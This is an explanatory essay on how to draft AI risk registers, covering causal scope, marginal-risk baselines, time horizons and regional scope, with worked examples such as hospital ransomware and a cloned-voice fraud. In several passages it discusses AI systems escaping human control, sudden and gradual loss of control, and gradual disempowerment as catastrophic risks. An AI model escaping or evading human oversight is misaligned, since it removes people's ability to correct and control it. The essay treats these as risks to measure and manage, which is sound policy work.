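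The call centre example shows that the same scope wording can produce different registers. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) treats mass unemployment from automation as a first-order effect and the political instability that follows as a second-order one. Koessler and colleagues would exclude the unemployment too. They differ on whether the employer's decision to cut staff counts as a separate step. A scope statement that says only "first-order effects" doesn't settle this, so it should also give a few examples of what is included and what is excluded.

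The first-order rule includes the emissions because they come directly from running AI, even though they mostly harm people who have no connection to the data centre. But no particular flood passes the but-for test, since the rest of the world's emissions would probably have caused it anyway. The register can avoid this problem by recording tonnes of carbon dioxide instead of floods.

The but-for and material contribution rules concern how much difference the AI made, while the first-order rule concerns how far along the causal chain the harm is. A register needs a rule of each kind. Material contribution with a first-order limit is a good default for a company, because it includes the malware even if the gang could have used another model, but excludes the porter's burglary.

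### What California and the OECD count

California's SB 53 uses contribution wording: the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) counts harm above the law's thresholds only if a frontier model would "materially contribute" to it, but doesn't define the phrase. A model that wrote most of the malware would surely qualify and one that only corrected the ransom note's spelling would not, but it is unclear whether a model that found one of the three security flaws the gang used would qualify.

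The law also excludes three kinds of risk:

- information from the model that the public can already find, in much the same form, somewhere other than in a foundation model's output;
- lawful activity of the federal government;
- harm that the model causes in combination with other software, if it didn't materially contribute.

Under the first exclusion, a developer can ignore the risk that its model gives out a poison recipe if the recipe is in a library book, but not if the only other source is a rival's chatbot, which also runs on a foundation model. If somebody posts the chatbot's answer on a website, though, the developer might argue that the website is now another source. The exclusion covers only information, so it doesn't apply when a model carries out a cyberattack itself.

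There is little reason to copy the second exclusion in a register meant to protect people, because a civilian killed in a lawful military strike suffers the same harm as one killed in an unlawful strike.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses a much wider definition. Its *Name it to tame it* defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of AI "directly or indirectly" causes harm to health, critical infrastructure, human rights, property, communities or the environment. This could include the data centre's emissions and the lost election. It could also include the call centre's job losses if they damaged a town, although the OECD doesn't say how much damage to a community is enough.

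The two texts have different purposes. SB 53 creates legal duties with penalties, so applying them on the basis of a vague or distant connection would be unfair to developers. The OECD wants to collect incidents and learn from their patterns, so including a doubtful case does little damage.

"Indirectly" can also cover less than it seems to. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), on reporting serious incidents, combines a but-for test with indirect causation, which it calls "secondary effects". In one of its examples, an AI system wrongly classes a patient as low risk, so a doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to find. In another, a recruitment system discards qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity. In all four of the Commission's examples, a person or organisation acts on one wrong output and somebody suffers. Koessler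 and colleagues would probably call these first-order effects. The draft also excludes incidents caused by users' unexpected errors. A drafter who copies the word "indirect" from a law should therefore check the examples before assuming that the word covers job losses.

### Marginal risk and its baseline

Marginal risk is the risk that an AI system adds to a stated baseline, such as the existing risk of attacks on hospitals by people without AI. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer it to total risk where AI makes an existing danger worse. It works less well for new dangers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates risk first without language models and then with them, except for loss of control, which has no such baseline.

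*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this method to attacks such as ransomware against small businesses. Its baseline is a world in which attackers make no significant use of AI, and the marginal risk is what AI adds when every attacker in the scenario uses it fully. With invented figures for hospitals, the calculation might go like this:

- Without AI, gangs make 200 attempts a year and 5% succeed, which gives 10 successful attacks.
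- With a new model, they make 400 attempts and 7.5% succeed, which gives 30.
- The model adds 20 successful attacks a year.

Williams and colleagues list four baselines that AI companies could use: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. Human performance suits the triage system because a hospital can compare the system with its nurses. The other three baselines, and the further baseline of a world without AI, give very different results for the malware.

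| What the gangs could otherwise use | Attacks a year without the new model | Attacks with it | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| The AI models of 2023 | 14 | 30 | 16 |
| The company's own previous model | 22 | 30 | 8 |
| A competitor's equally capable model | 30 | 30 | 0 |

It is reasonable to compare a model with what people already have. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, with existing tools and proprietary models, because a release that only copies cheap and accessible capabilities adds little risk. But it also warns that a comparison at release isn't enough, since users can later retrain the model and weaken its safeguards.

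The main objection is that the baseline keeps rising. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls comparison between successive open-weight releases a "slippery slope" that could easily lead to exponential growth in overall risk. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that comparing new models with earlier AI can make people gradually accept intolerable risks as normal. In the table, a company that compares its new model only with its previous one counts 8 more attacks and leaves out the 12 that earlier models had already added.

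*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers at least state whether their baseline includes modern AI, since their policies are inconsistent about this. A register can also record total risk as well as the increase over the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues point out that traditional safety management already uses two totals, the risk before any safeguards and the risk that remains after them. Neither total changes when a competitor releases a model that the gangs don't use.

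The no-AI baseline is the safest choice for deciding whether a risk belongs in the register. It becomes harder to estimate as criminals adopt AI, because eventually nobody can observe how they would manage without it. Today's AI is a better baseline for narrower decisions, such as whether one more safeguard on one model is worth adding.

### Stating the increase in absolute terms

Koessler and colleagues recommend expressing marginal risk as an absolute increase, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. If a country had 100,000 heart attack deaths and two shark deaths a year, the first rise would mean 5,000 more deaths a year and the second would mean one more every ten years. A rule that allowed increases of up to 5% would permit the 5,000 extra heart attack deaths but forbid one extra shark death a year, a 50% rise.

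The same problem arises when a developer reports that a model "doubles the risk" of a biological attack. Imagine an attack that would kill a million people:

- If its yearly probability rises from 1 in a million to 2 in a million, the model adds one expected death a year.
- If its yearly probability rises from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the model adds 1,000 expected deaths a year.

Percentage points can mislead too. The second increase is only 0.1 percentage points, which sounds trivial unless readers also know that the harm is a million deaths. An entry should give the baseline probability, the new probability and the size of the harm, so that readers can calculate the increase in expected harm.

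### How a competitor baseline excuses everyone

Suppose five developers have equally capable models. If all five block requests for malware, there are 10 successful attacks on hospitals a year. If even one doesn't, attackers switch to its model and there are 30. Once one developer has dropped its safeguards, each of the others can calculate that dropping its own would add nothing, since there would be 30 attacks either way. Once all five have dropped them, the first developer can calculate that its own lack of safeguards adds nothing either. Each developer's register then shows a marginal risk of zero, although the five models together cause 20 more attacks a year.

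This reasoning appears in company policies. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred to marginal risk relative to competitors, some only implicitly. Under its policy at that time, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent protection, because its own addition to the risk would be small. In that case, it would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI's policy had a similar provision, but required the company to announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Meta counted a model as reaching its critical threshold only if the threat wouldn't occur without "this particular model". This is a but-for test, so if two equally capable models were available, neither would meet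 it.

The companies are right that an expensive safeguard on one model may protect nobody if the gang can get identical help elsewhere. But Williams and colleagues show that this depends on several conditions. The gang has to know about the other model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both together. The company also has to judge its competitor's capabilities and safeguards correctly, often without access to the details. Even a company's own model can be hard to judge. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections while it was still working out whether the model needed them.

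The argument is weaker still for accidents. If two chatbots, each with a million users, give dangerous medical advice, twice as many people are at risk as with one. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. Airlines face a similar kind of risk, and Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline cut its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

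Small increases in risk add up. The LessWrong essay *marginal risk is bs* describes ten hypothetical companies that each increase the risk by 1% a month, for a total of about 10%. At that rate, the risk would more than triple in a year (1.1^12 is about 3.1), though no company would have added more than 1% in any month. A company could also stay under any limit by releasing the same improvement in smaller steps.

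A reader's comment on the essay gives an example in which a late entrant seems to add little risk because the danger is already high. In the example, each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and the first such AI has a 90% chance of being unsafe. With one developer, the chance of catastrophe is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. A second developer raises it to 86.4%, and a third to 89.3%. The third developer could describe its marginal risk as under three percentage points while taking part in a project that will probably kill everyone.

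A no-AI baseline prevents these excuses, but it can exaggerate the total when several companies' registers are added together. In the malware example, each of the five developers would record 20 additional attacks, and a ministry that added them would get 100. Each developer should therefore note in its entry that the other four are counting the same 20 attacks.

### Order, linearity and slow harms

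Chin describes six kinds of catastrophic AI risk along seven dimensions, two of which are especially useful for deciding how far along the causal chain a register should go. Order separates first-order effects from second-order effects, which follow as unintended consequences. Linearity separates harms that arise through a simple chain of events from those that involve feedback loops, cascades or unforeseen interactions. These nonlinear harms are often called structural risks.

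| Risk | Order | Linearity |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks | First | Linear |
| Cyberattacks | First | Linear |
| Sudden loss of control | First | Linear |
| Gradual loss of control | Variable in the text, first in the summary | Non-linear |
| Environmental harm | First | Linear |
| Geopolitical conflict | Second | Non-linear |

A limit on the number of steps works well for a linear risk such as a cyberattack, but not for a risk whose causal chain loops back on itself. Suppose companies automate because their competitors did. The resulting unemployment makes customers poorer and puts more pressure on companies to cut costs, which pushes them to automate further. Nobody can say how many steps separate an AI model from a job lost after many rounds of this, so a drafter has to include or exclude a non-linear risk by name.

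Excluding every downstream effect would shorten a register but might leave out some of the largest harms. Chin describes accumulating risk as a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society until one critical event causes a catastrophe. A register that assessed each disruption separately might include none of them. The 2010 Flash Crash, which briefly erased almost $1 trillion from the stock market in under half an hour, came after automated trading had been spreading for years.

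Gradual disempowerment is a more extreme possibility, in which people slowly lose influence because society no longer needs them. Saeri and colleagues summarise the argument that power is spread as widely as it is partly because economies and governments depend on human work, thought and consent. Workers can strike, customers can go elsewhere and citizens can vote. If AI replaced enough of what people contribute, these checks might weaken even if no model malfunctioned and no criminal misused one. A first-order rule could therefore exclude every step of the process.

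The objections to including such harms are mostly practical. When a town declines after its call centre closes, AI may be one cause alongside high rents and a new motorway. The harm is also hard to measure. Saeri and colleagues suspect that the experts in their study could picture severity levels more easily for security harms than for gradual social and economic change, which may have distorted the ratings. An entry may also have no useful owner. Chin notes that the capabilities behind gradual disempowerment are largely desirable, so most of the response would have to come later, from people who manage how society adopts AI and ensure others can still meet their basic needs.

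These are good reasons for a company to keep slow, society-wide harms off its main list, but they don't show that the harms are small or unmanageable. Chin's comparison for environmental risk is the damage that refrigerator chemicals did to the ozone layer. Scientists proposed the mechanism in 1974, and in 1987 governments signed an agreement to phase out the chemicals. They measured and controlled the cause even though no one could have traced a particular skin cancer to a particular refrigerator.

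A government register should include downstream effects that could be severe and track an observable measure for each, such as the share of national income that goes to workers. A company can usually stop at first-order effects, but it should also include later effects over which its decisions have unusual influence. For example, a developer that sells most of a country's call-centre software knows more about the coming job losses than the government does, and could warn it before they happen.

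Drawing the causal pathway helps with these decisions. Chin's pathway models start with a hazard, continue through an event to a consequence, and mark where somebody could intervene. For the hospital attack, the hazard is an AI model with offensive cyber capabilities, the event is the attack, and the consequence is the damage to the hospital and its patients. The developer can limit the model's capabilities, the hospital can strengthen its defences, and the health service can plan where to send patients. A drafter can then draw a line across the diagram to show where the register stops and who is responsible beyond it.

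### Recording a cause without counting its harm twice

Tracing pathways also shows when a register lists a cause alongside its own effects. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, experts rated "competitive dynamics", a race in which developers rush out unsafe systems, alongside risks such as cyberattacks and dangerous capabilities. An expert who gave the race a high chance of catastrophe may well have been thinking of a cyberattack or an escaped model, both of which were rated separately. This overlap doesn't matter in a study that compares risks one at a time, but it distorts any total because the same catastrophe may be counted twice.

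Suppose a government register contains these three entries, with invented figures:

| Entry | Expected deaths a year | Deaths that depend on the race |
|---|---|---|
| Malware attacks on hospitals | 50 | 20 |
| Dangerous medical advice from chatbots | 30 | 16 |
| A race between developers | 36 | 36 |

The middle column adds up to 116 deaths, but only 80 people would die. The 36 deaths listed under the race are already counted in the first two rows, where developers skipped tests they would otherwise have done.

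Deleting the entry for the race would correct the total but hide a useful place to intervene. It is better to keep the entry, leave its death count blank, and link it to the two harms the race makes worse. A minister considering a treaty to slow the race can then see that the treaty might prevent up to 36 deaths a year. If the race could also cause a harm not already in the register, such as a war between rival states, that harm needs its own row, linked to the race.

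The linked figures also should not be added across causes, because the same death can be counted more than once. Of the 50 malware deaths, outdated hospital software might be a necessary cause of 45 and the race a necessary cause of 20. These add up to 65 because at least 15 deaths depend on both. Fixing either cause would prevent those 15, so if a ministry fixed the software first, the treaty would prevent fewer deaths.

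## Choosing a time horizon

A register's time horizon is the period within which an event or its harm must occur to be counted. Drafters often write it as a single figure, such as "the next twelve months", without saying whether the event or the harm must occur in that period. A harm can take years to occur even when it is only one causal step away from an AI system.

### Three periods in one figure

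The time horizon could refer to when somebody builds or uses the system, when the harmful event happens, or when people suffer the harm. With the triage system, all three can happen in one afternoon, but a weapons project can spread them over more than a decade. Suppose that in early 2027 a language model helps a group plan a biological weapon. The group spends three years on equipment and failed attempts before attacking in 2030, and some survivors die of lung damage during the 2030s.

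A register for 2027 with a twelve-month horizon includes this risk if the limit applies to the use of the model, but not if it applies to the attack or the deaths. Koessler and colleagues use the same example to show what a twelve-month limit on harm would miss, since developing a biological weapon may take several years. Later registers may also omit the attack without breaking their own rules, because the developer may have withdrawn the model by 2030, and a register of the models then in service would have no entry for it.

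The dates in this table are invented.

| Case | System used | Harmful event | Harm felt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The triage system ranks a septic patient as non-urgent | March 2027 | The same day | The same day, or for life if the patient survives with an amputation |
| A group gets a model's help with a weapon | Early 2027 | 2030 | 2030 to 2040 |
| A thief steals recordings from the voice company | 2027, when customers record their voices | 2028 | 2031, when a fraudster uses them to pass a bank's voice check |
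| The hiring tool rejects a disabled applicant | 2027 | 2027 | Years of lower pay |

A drafter can avoid the problem by setting one time limit for uses and another for the events they cause. For most companies, it makes sense to cover the coming year's uses, because the company is about to decide on them, and to count events that those uses could cause over a longer period, such as five years. Once an event is in scope, the register should count all of its harm. If it counted harm only until the end of the year, a patient who lost a leg in December would appear to suffer less than one who lost a leg in January.

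An entry should also stay open after the company retires the system, until the period for events ends. For a model that anyone can download, the period of use has no clear end, because the developer can't recall the copies.

### Horizons in use

Published horizons range from twelve months, which Koessler and colleagues suggest for frontier AI, to twenty years. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains the periods used for the country's main list of possible emergencies, and its *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers slower problems. The other two horizons come from the Delphi study and the World Economic Forum's annual survey, the *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026).

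| Source | Horizon | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Koessler and colleagues | 12 months | Fits the yearly business cycle |
| UK National Risk Register | 2 years for malicious risks, 5 years for others | Malicious threats can change much more quickly |
| Saeri and colleagues (Delphi study) | 5 years | Near enough to use observable trends, far enough to include sudden advances in AI |
| World Economic Forum | 2 and 10 years, plus the current year | Helps decision-makers balance current crises and longer-term priorities |
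| UK Chronic Risks Analysis | Scenarios from 1 year to 20 years and beyond | Probability scores work less well for lasting, system-wide problems |

Koessler and colleagues note that a longer period is more comprehensive, but a shorter one is easier to assess. The business cycle is a good reason to review a register every year, but a weaker reason to ignore later risks, because criminals' plans don't depend on it. A company's plans can also make a risk seem less urgent than it is. In interviews for *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a developer of AI agents gave low priority to the risk of exploiting users' trust because it was "much longer along the road map, not right now".

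The UK register and the Delphi study deal with rapid change in opposite ways. The UK uses a shorter period for threats that change quickly, because an estimate of what terrorists will do in four years is of little use. Saeri and colleagues lengthened theirs so that experts would consider advances that hadn't happened yet. Both choices are reasonable, because a government that keeps updating its register doesn't need to look as far ahead as a study that surveys experts once. According to Professional Security's *UK risk register digest*, the UK used to assess all risks over two years and extended the period to five only for non-malicious risks such as pandemics.

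In the UK, AI falls mostly outside both periods. The government separates acute risks, which are discrete events that need an emergency response, from chronic risks, which gradually wear down the economy, security or way of life. The UK Government (2023) limited the register to acute risks to make it easier for emergency planners to use. It classes AI as chronic, along with climate change and antibiotic resistance.

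This works well for the slow loss of jobs, which doesn't happen on a particular day. It works less well for a sudden loss of control over an AI system, which would need an emergency response. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that a minister was asked in February whether the national register's next edition would include such scenarios. He replied that the register treats AI as a chronic risk and that the technology department keeps a separate AI risk register, which includes loss of control. So the government tracks the risk, but a hospital planner who reads only the national register might not know that. A drafter should sort each AI risk by how it would unfold, because some would develop gradually and others suddenly.

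### How AI's rank changes between two years and ten

The World Economic Forum surveyed over 1,300 experts and leaders between 12 August and 22 September 2025. They rated how severe each of 33 global risks was likely to be over two years and over ten years. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" rose more places than any other risk from the two-year ranking to the ten-year ranking.

| Risk | Rank over 2 years | Rank over 10 years |
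|---|---|---|
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 30th | 5th |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 2nd | 4th |
| Cyber insecurity | 6th | 8th |
| Extreme weather events | 4th | 1st |
| Geoeconomic confrontation (such as sanctions and trade wars) | 1st | 19th |

A government that kept only the ten highest risks would therefore leave AI out under the two-year horizon and put it near the top under the longer one. The World Economic Forum offers two explanations for the low two-year rank. Respondents may have seen AI's harms as still distant, in which case a longer horizon would bring AI into the register. Or they may have seen them as part of more current risks, such as misinformation and armed conflict, in which case AI is already in the register under other headings and the drafter needs to link those entries.

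AI also ranked 8th for 2026, compared with 30th for the two years to 2028, but the two rankings come from different questions. For 2026, respondents each picked the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis, and 4% picked AI. A risk can rank high on that question if a few people are very worried, even if most would rate it as mild. Ranks from the two questions shouldn't go in the same column of a register.

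### Converting a probability from one period to another

Suppose experts give a disaster a 10% chance of happening within five years, and a company wants the figure for one year. If the rate is constant, the chance of avoiding the disaster in any one year is the fifth root of 0.9, or about 0.979, so the chance of it happening is about 2.1%. Over ten years, the chance is 1 − 0.9², or 19%.

Dividing a 10% chance over five years by five gives 2% for one year, and doubling it gives 20% for ten years. Both are close enough here, but the shortcut fails for more likely events. Doubling a 60% chance over five years gives an impossible 120% over ten, when the correct figure is 84%.

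The constant rate is a strong assumption, because AI systems are becoming more capable and more widely used. Suppose instead that the rate doubles every year. If the first year's rate is r, the rates over five years are r, 2r, 4r, 8r and 16r, which add up to 31r. For the five-year chance to be 10%, 31r must equal −ln(0.9), or about 0.105, so r is about 0.0034.

| Year | Constant rate | Rate doubles each year |
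|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 0.34% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 0.68% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| 4 | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 2.1% | 5.3% |
| First five years together | 10% | 10% |
| Ten years, if the pattern continues | 19% | 97% |

On the UK register's scale, a 10% chance of a disaster over five years earns a likelihood score of 4 out of 5. A one-year register would give the same risk a 3 if the rate were constant and a 2 if it were doubling every year. With a doubling rate, the disaster would be over fifteen times as likely in the fifth year as in the first, if it hadn't happened already.

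Nobody knows whether any AI risk doubles every year, and assuming that one does quickly produces very high probabilities, such as the 97% figure. Better safeguards could stop or reverse the growth. But a constant rate is also an assumption, so an entry that converts a probability between time horizons should state which assumption it used.

A limit on acceptable risk also has to change with the period. Koessler and colleagues recommend a stricter limit for a shorter period, just as they do for a narrower type of risk. A limit of 1% over five years is equivalent to about 0.2% a year. If a company switched to a one-year horizon and kept the limit at 1%, it could accept a risk of 4.9% over five years without appearing to have relaxed its limit.

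Mixing time periods can also distort comparisons within one register. In the UK register, a cyberattack with a 4% chance over two years and an accident with a 4% chance over five both score 3 for likelihood. But the attack has about a 2% chance of happening in any single year, and the accident about 0.8%. A planner who treated them as equally likely would put too few resources into cyber defence.

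Copied figures go out of date for a similar reason. The Delphi study's five years end in September 2030, so if a drafter copies a 10% figure from it in December 2026, only three and three-quarter years of the period remain. At a constant rate, the chance for the remaining period is about 7.6%. Writing "by September 2030" in an entry is safer than writing "within five years".

### The dispute over near-term and long-term risks

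Some people want a short horizon because they fear that talk of future catastrophes takes attention away from people whom AI already harms. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) sets out the argument that talent, funding and attention are limited, so a focus on unlikely disasters diverts them from present harms, which fall disproportionately on marginalised groups. On this view, the result is "deferred justice", in which fairness has to wait until somebody has dealt with the speculative risks.

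The argument has had prominent supporters. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers. But the Lords committee did not rule out catastrophe, and it noted that early-warning indicators were lacking.

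*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps. In one version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, and this distracts from present harms. The first step could fail because the release of ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the worry. The second could fail because more investment doesn't necessarily mean less work on present harms. Another version, about technology executives, is harder to dismiss, because executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could well distract from harms their products cause now.

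### An experiment on distraction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total:

- Study 1, February 2024: 3,000 people in the US.
- Study 2, May 2024: 1,500 people in the US and 1,500 in the UK.
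- Study 3, June 2024: 4,800 people in the US.

In each study, the researchers assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with their opening text, about either the existential risks, the immediate risks or the benefits of AI. The fourth read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers.

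Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3.

If the headlines also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms such as bias and misinformation should have fallen. The table shows how they changed. The p-value, adjusted for the number of tests, is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

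| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

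Only one of the seven changes is negative. It is also the largest and only just misses the usual cut-off, so the experiments did find some sign of distraction. But Study 3, which had more participants, didn't reproduce it. In that study, people in every group also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make readers indifferent to present harms. It is much weaker evidence about registers, because a participant can rate two harms highly without a trade-off, while a committee that spends an hour on one has an hour less for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the results leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

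*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues from earlier evidence and a message test with 1,063 people that the public worries more about AI when campaigners talk about nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damaged relationships, than when they talk about extinction. A committee of ordinary people may therefore neglect distant risks without anyone deciding to. The simplest way to keep both kinds of risk on the agenda is to reserve time for each, for example by giving two-thirds of every meeting to harms that are already happening and the rest to later ones.

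### Is the division real?

Several researchers reject the choice between near-term and long-term risks. *Mind the Gap!* observes that the two camps often work on the same problem under different names. Both want to know why a system produced its answer, for instance, but ethics researchers call for transparency while safety researchers study interpretability. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compared the words the two fields use. Ethics papers discussed fairness, working conditions and the environment much more. Terms for catastrophic risks appeared only in safety papers, but so did terms for technical bugs and errors on unfamiliar data, which are problems that systems have today. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the safety literature, also concludes that the division may be too simple.

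*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes a stronger claim, that the social and political effects of existing AI may make other existential risks worse. For example, people who have seen hundreds of deepfakes might ignore a genuine government warning during a deadly pandemic. If so, a register that addresses deepfakes now also helps with pandemics. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further and recommends assuming that claims that one AI worry distracts from another are false unless somebody shows otherwise.

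That goes too far for a register, because some measures help with only one kind of risk. Testing a hiring tool for bias against disabled applicants, for example, does nothing to stop a biological attack. The terms "near-term" and "long-term" each combine a date, a degree of severity and a strength of evidence, which don't always go together. Catastrophic risks can be near-term: the experts in the Delphi study gave 18 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030. A rejected applicant's lower pay is a modest harm by comparison, but it may last for thirty years. If the register lists date, severity and evidence in separate columns, a committee can discuss whether the evidence for a risk is weak without also arguing about whether the risk is far away.

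### Acting early on irreversible harms

Grey and Segerie point out that nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe. Defences have to be in place beforehand, so the horizon also needs to cover the time it takes to build them. If a defence takes four years to build, the risk will enter a register with a two-year horizon about two years too late.

The doubling example illustrates the harm of waiting. Suppose the disaster would kill a million people, and a ministry needs two years to build a defence that would prevent it.

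- If the ministry starts now, the defence is ready at the beginning of year 3. The chance of disaster before then is about 1%.
- If it waits until the yearly chance exceeds 1%, it starts at the beginning of year 3 and finishes at the beginning of year 5. The chance of disaster before then is about 5%.

The delay adds four percentage points, or 40,000 expected deaths. For a harm that the ministry could undo, such as a wrongly refused benefit payment, waiting would do far less damage and would let the ministry see what the problem looks like.

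Acting early also has drawbacks. The ministry might spend two years defending against the wrong threat, since the systems that eventually cause trouble may work differently from today's. Koessler and colleagues also worry about locking in safety measures too early. One option is to start with measures that would help whatever the cause. The UK government already prepares for consequences that many emergencies share, such as disrupted essential services, by keeping national stockpiles and expert response teams.

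The argument for a longer horizon applies when a harm is irreversible and the response to it is slow. Irreversibility alone isn't enough, because immediate harms can be irreversible too, such as the death of a septic patient this afternoon. A drafter can check for both conditions by adding a column for how long the response would take. The horizon for events should be at least as long as the longest response time in that column.

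### Review dates and capability triggers

Some organisations can't say anything useful about risks more than a year away. They can keep a short horizon if they arrange to reassess the risks in time. A review date reopens an entry on a fixed day. A capability trigger reopens it when an AI system becomes able to do something specified in advance.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because tests of what a model can do are much less uncertain than estimates of the risk it poses. A developer could measure the computing power used in training even before it can test the model's capabilities. Koessler and colleagues consider computing power a very imperfect guide to risk, but a useful first filter for choosing which models to examine closely.

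A small developer might leave the weapons project out of its active list but keep an entry that reads, "Reopen if any available model scores above 50% on the agreed test of laboratory troubleshooting, or on 1 March 2027, whichever comes first." The entry covers any available model because the group could switch to another company's. It also needs to name someone to check the scores.

AI is progressing too quickly for a company to rely on calendar dates alone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review from April, found that surveys of AI researchers have consistently moved towards earlier dates. In a survey published in 2016, researchers gave roughly a 50% chance that AI could match people at most jobs by the middle of the century, and later surveys brought that date forward. A risk postponed because of an old forecast may therefore need attention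 years earlier than planned. Among other weaknesses, survey results are sensitive to how the question is worded. The review describes a partial remedy, which is to question the same panel of experts repeatedly, making it easier to tell a real change of mind from noise. A company can likewise question the same risk owners at each review.

The risk from an individual model can change even faster. OpenAI warned that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, then confirmed two weeks later that it had. A register reviewed yearly could have kept the old assessment for months, while a review triggered by the announcement would have reopened the entry that day.

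Since 2025 the UK government has been able to update the National Risk Register as often as needed, according to *Navigating Risks in 2025* (2025) from BCI, a professional body for business continuity. AI is one of the fastest-changing risks, but its chapter is in the Chronic Risks Analysis, a snapshot that the government plans to replace before the end of the current Parliament, which could run until 2029. To help make up for the slower updates, the government requires risk owners to show at each update of the main register how chronic risks such as AI affect emergencies.

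Triggers only partly replace a long horizon. Slow harms, such as a fall in workers' share of national income, don't show up in tests of a model, so they need a trigger based on a social or economic measure. A capability may also appear suddenly, or the developer may not have tested for it. A trigger set at the level where a model becomes dangerous leaves no time to respond. If the defence takes two years, the trigger must be set at a level that models are likely to reach about two years before the dangerous one, and choosing that level requires a forecast.

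## Choosing a region

A company can build an AI system in one country, a criminal can use it from a second, and the victim can live in a third. A drafter who writes "risks in Italy" or "our European business" hasn't said which of these places must be inside the region. A fourth place to consider is wherever the register's owner has the authority to act.

### One fraud under four rules

In early 2025, criminals cloned the voice of Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, to phone some of the country's richest people. Euronews (2025) reports that the targets included the fashion designer Giorgio Armani, and that the callers wanted about €1 million sent to a Hong Kong account to free Italian journalists supposedly kidnapped in the Middle East. Massimo Moratti, a Milan oil businessman, paid nearly that much in two transfers. LaPresse's *Milan Crosetto scam Moratti's money found in Dutch account*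 (2025) reports that Milan prosecutors blocked the money in a Dutch account through international judicial cooperation. ANSA's *Crosetto fraud suspect has grave criminal record history* (2025) reports that the two suspects were Dutch nationals.

These reports trace the money and the suspects but not the software. If an American company built the voice tool and the callers were in the Netherlands, each rule would give three governments different results.

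| The risk goes in if this place is in the country | Italian register | Dutch register | US register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the developer built the system | Out | Out | In |
| Where somebody uses it | In only if answering a call counts as use | In | Out |
| Where the harm lands | In | Out | Out |
| Where the register's owner has authority | In: police can warn likely targets | In: courts can freeze the account | In: regulators can set rules for the developer |

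The first rule is nearly useless to a victim's government, which may never learn which tool the criminals used. It makes more sense for a country with many AI developers, because somebody there can add safeguards before a product goes on sale. The second rule needs a definition of use, since the software ran in one country and its output had its effect in another.

The third rule, which most people would probably choose, puts Moratti's loss in the Italian register. But if every country followed it, the Dutch register would omit a gang operating from Dutch territory, and the American one would omit a product that American regulators could change.

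The fourth rule, like the limit in Article 9 of the EU's AI Act, selects risks first by what somebody can control and then by who gets hurt. Italy couldn't freeze a Dutch bank account without help, so a strict reading of the rule would leave that part of the fraud out of Italy's register.

A government can avoid most of these gaps by including a risk if the developer, the user or the victim is in the country. The register can then list who has authority to act in a separate column. The Italian entry could name the Dutch authorities as the people to ask for a freeze, and give a phone number that is answered at weekends.

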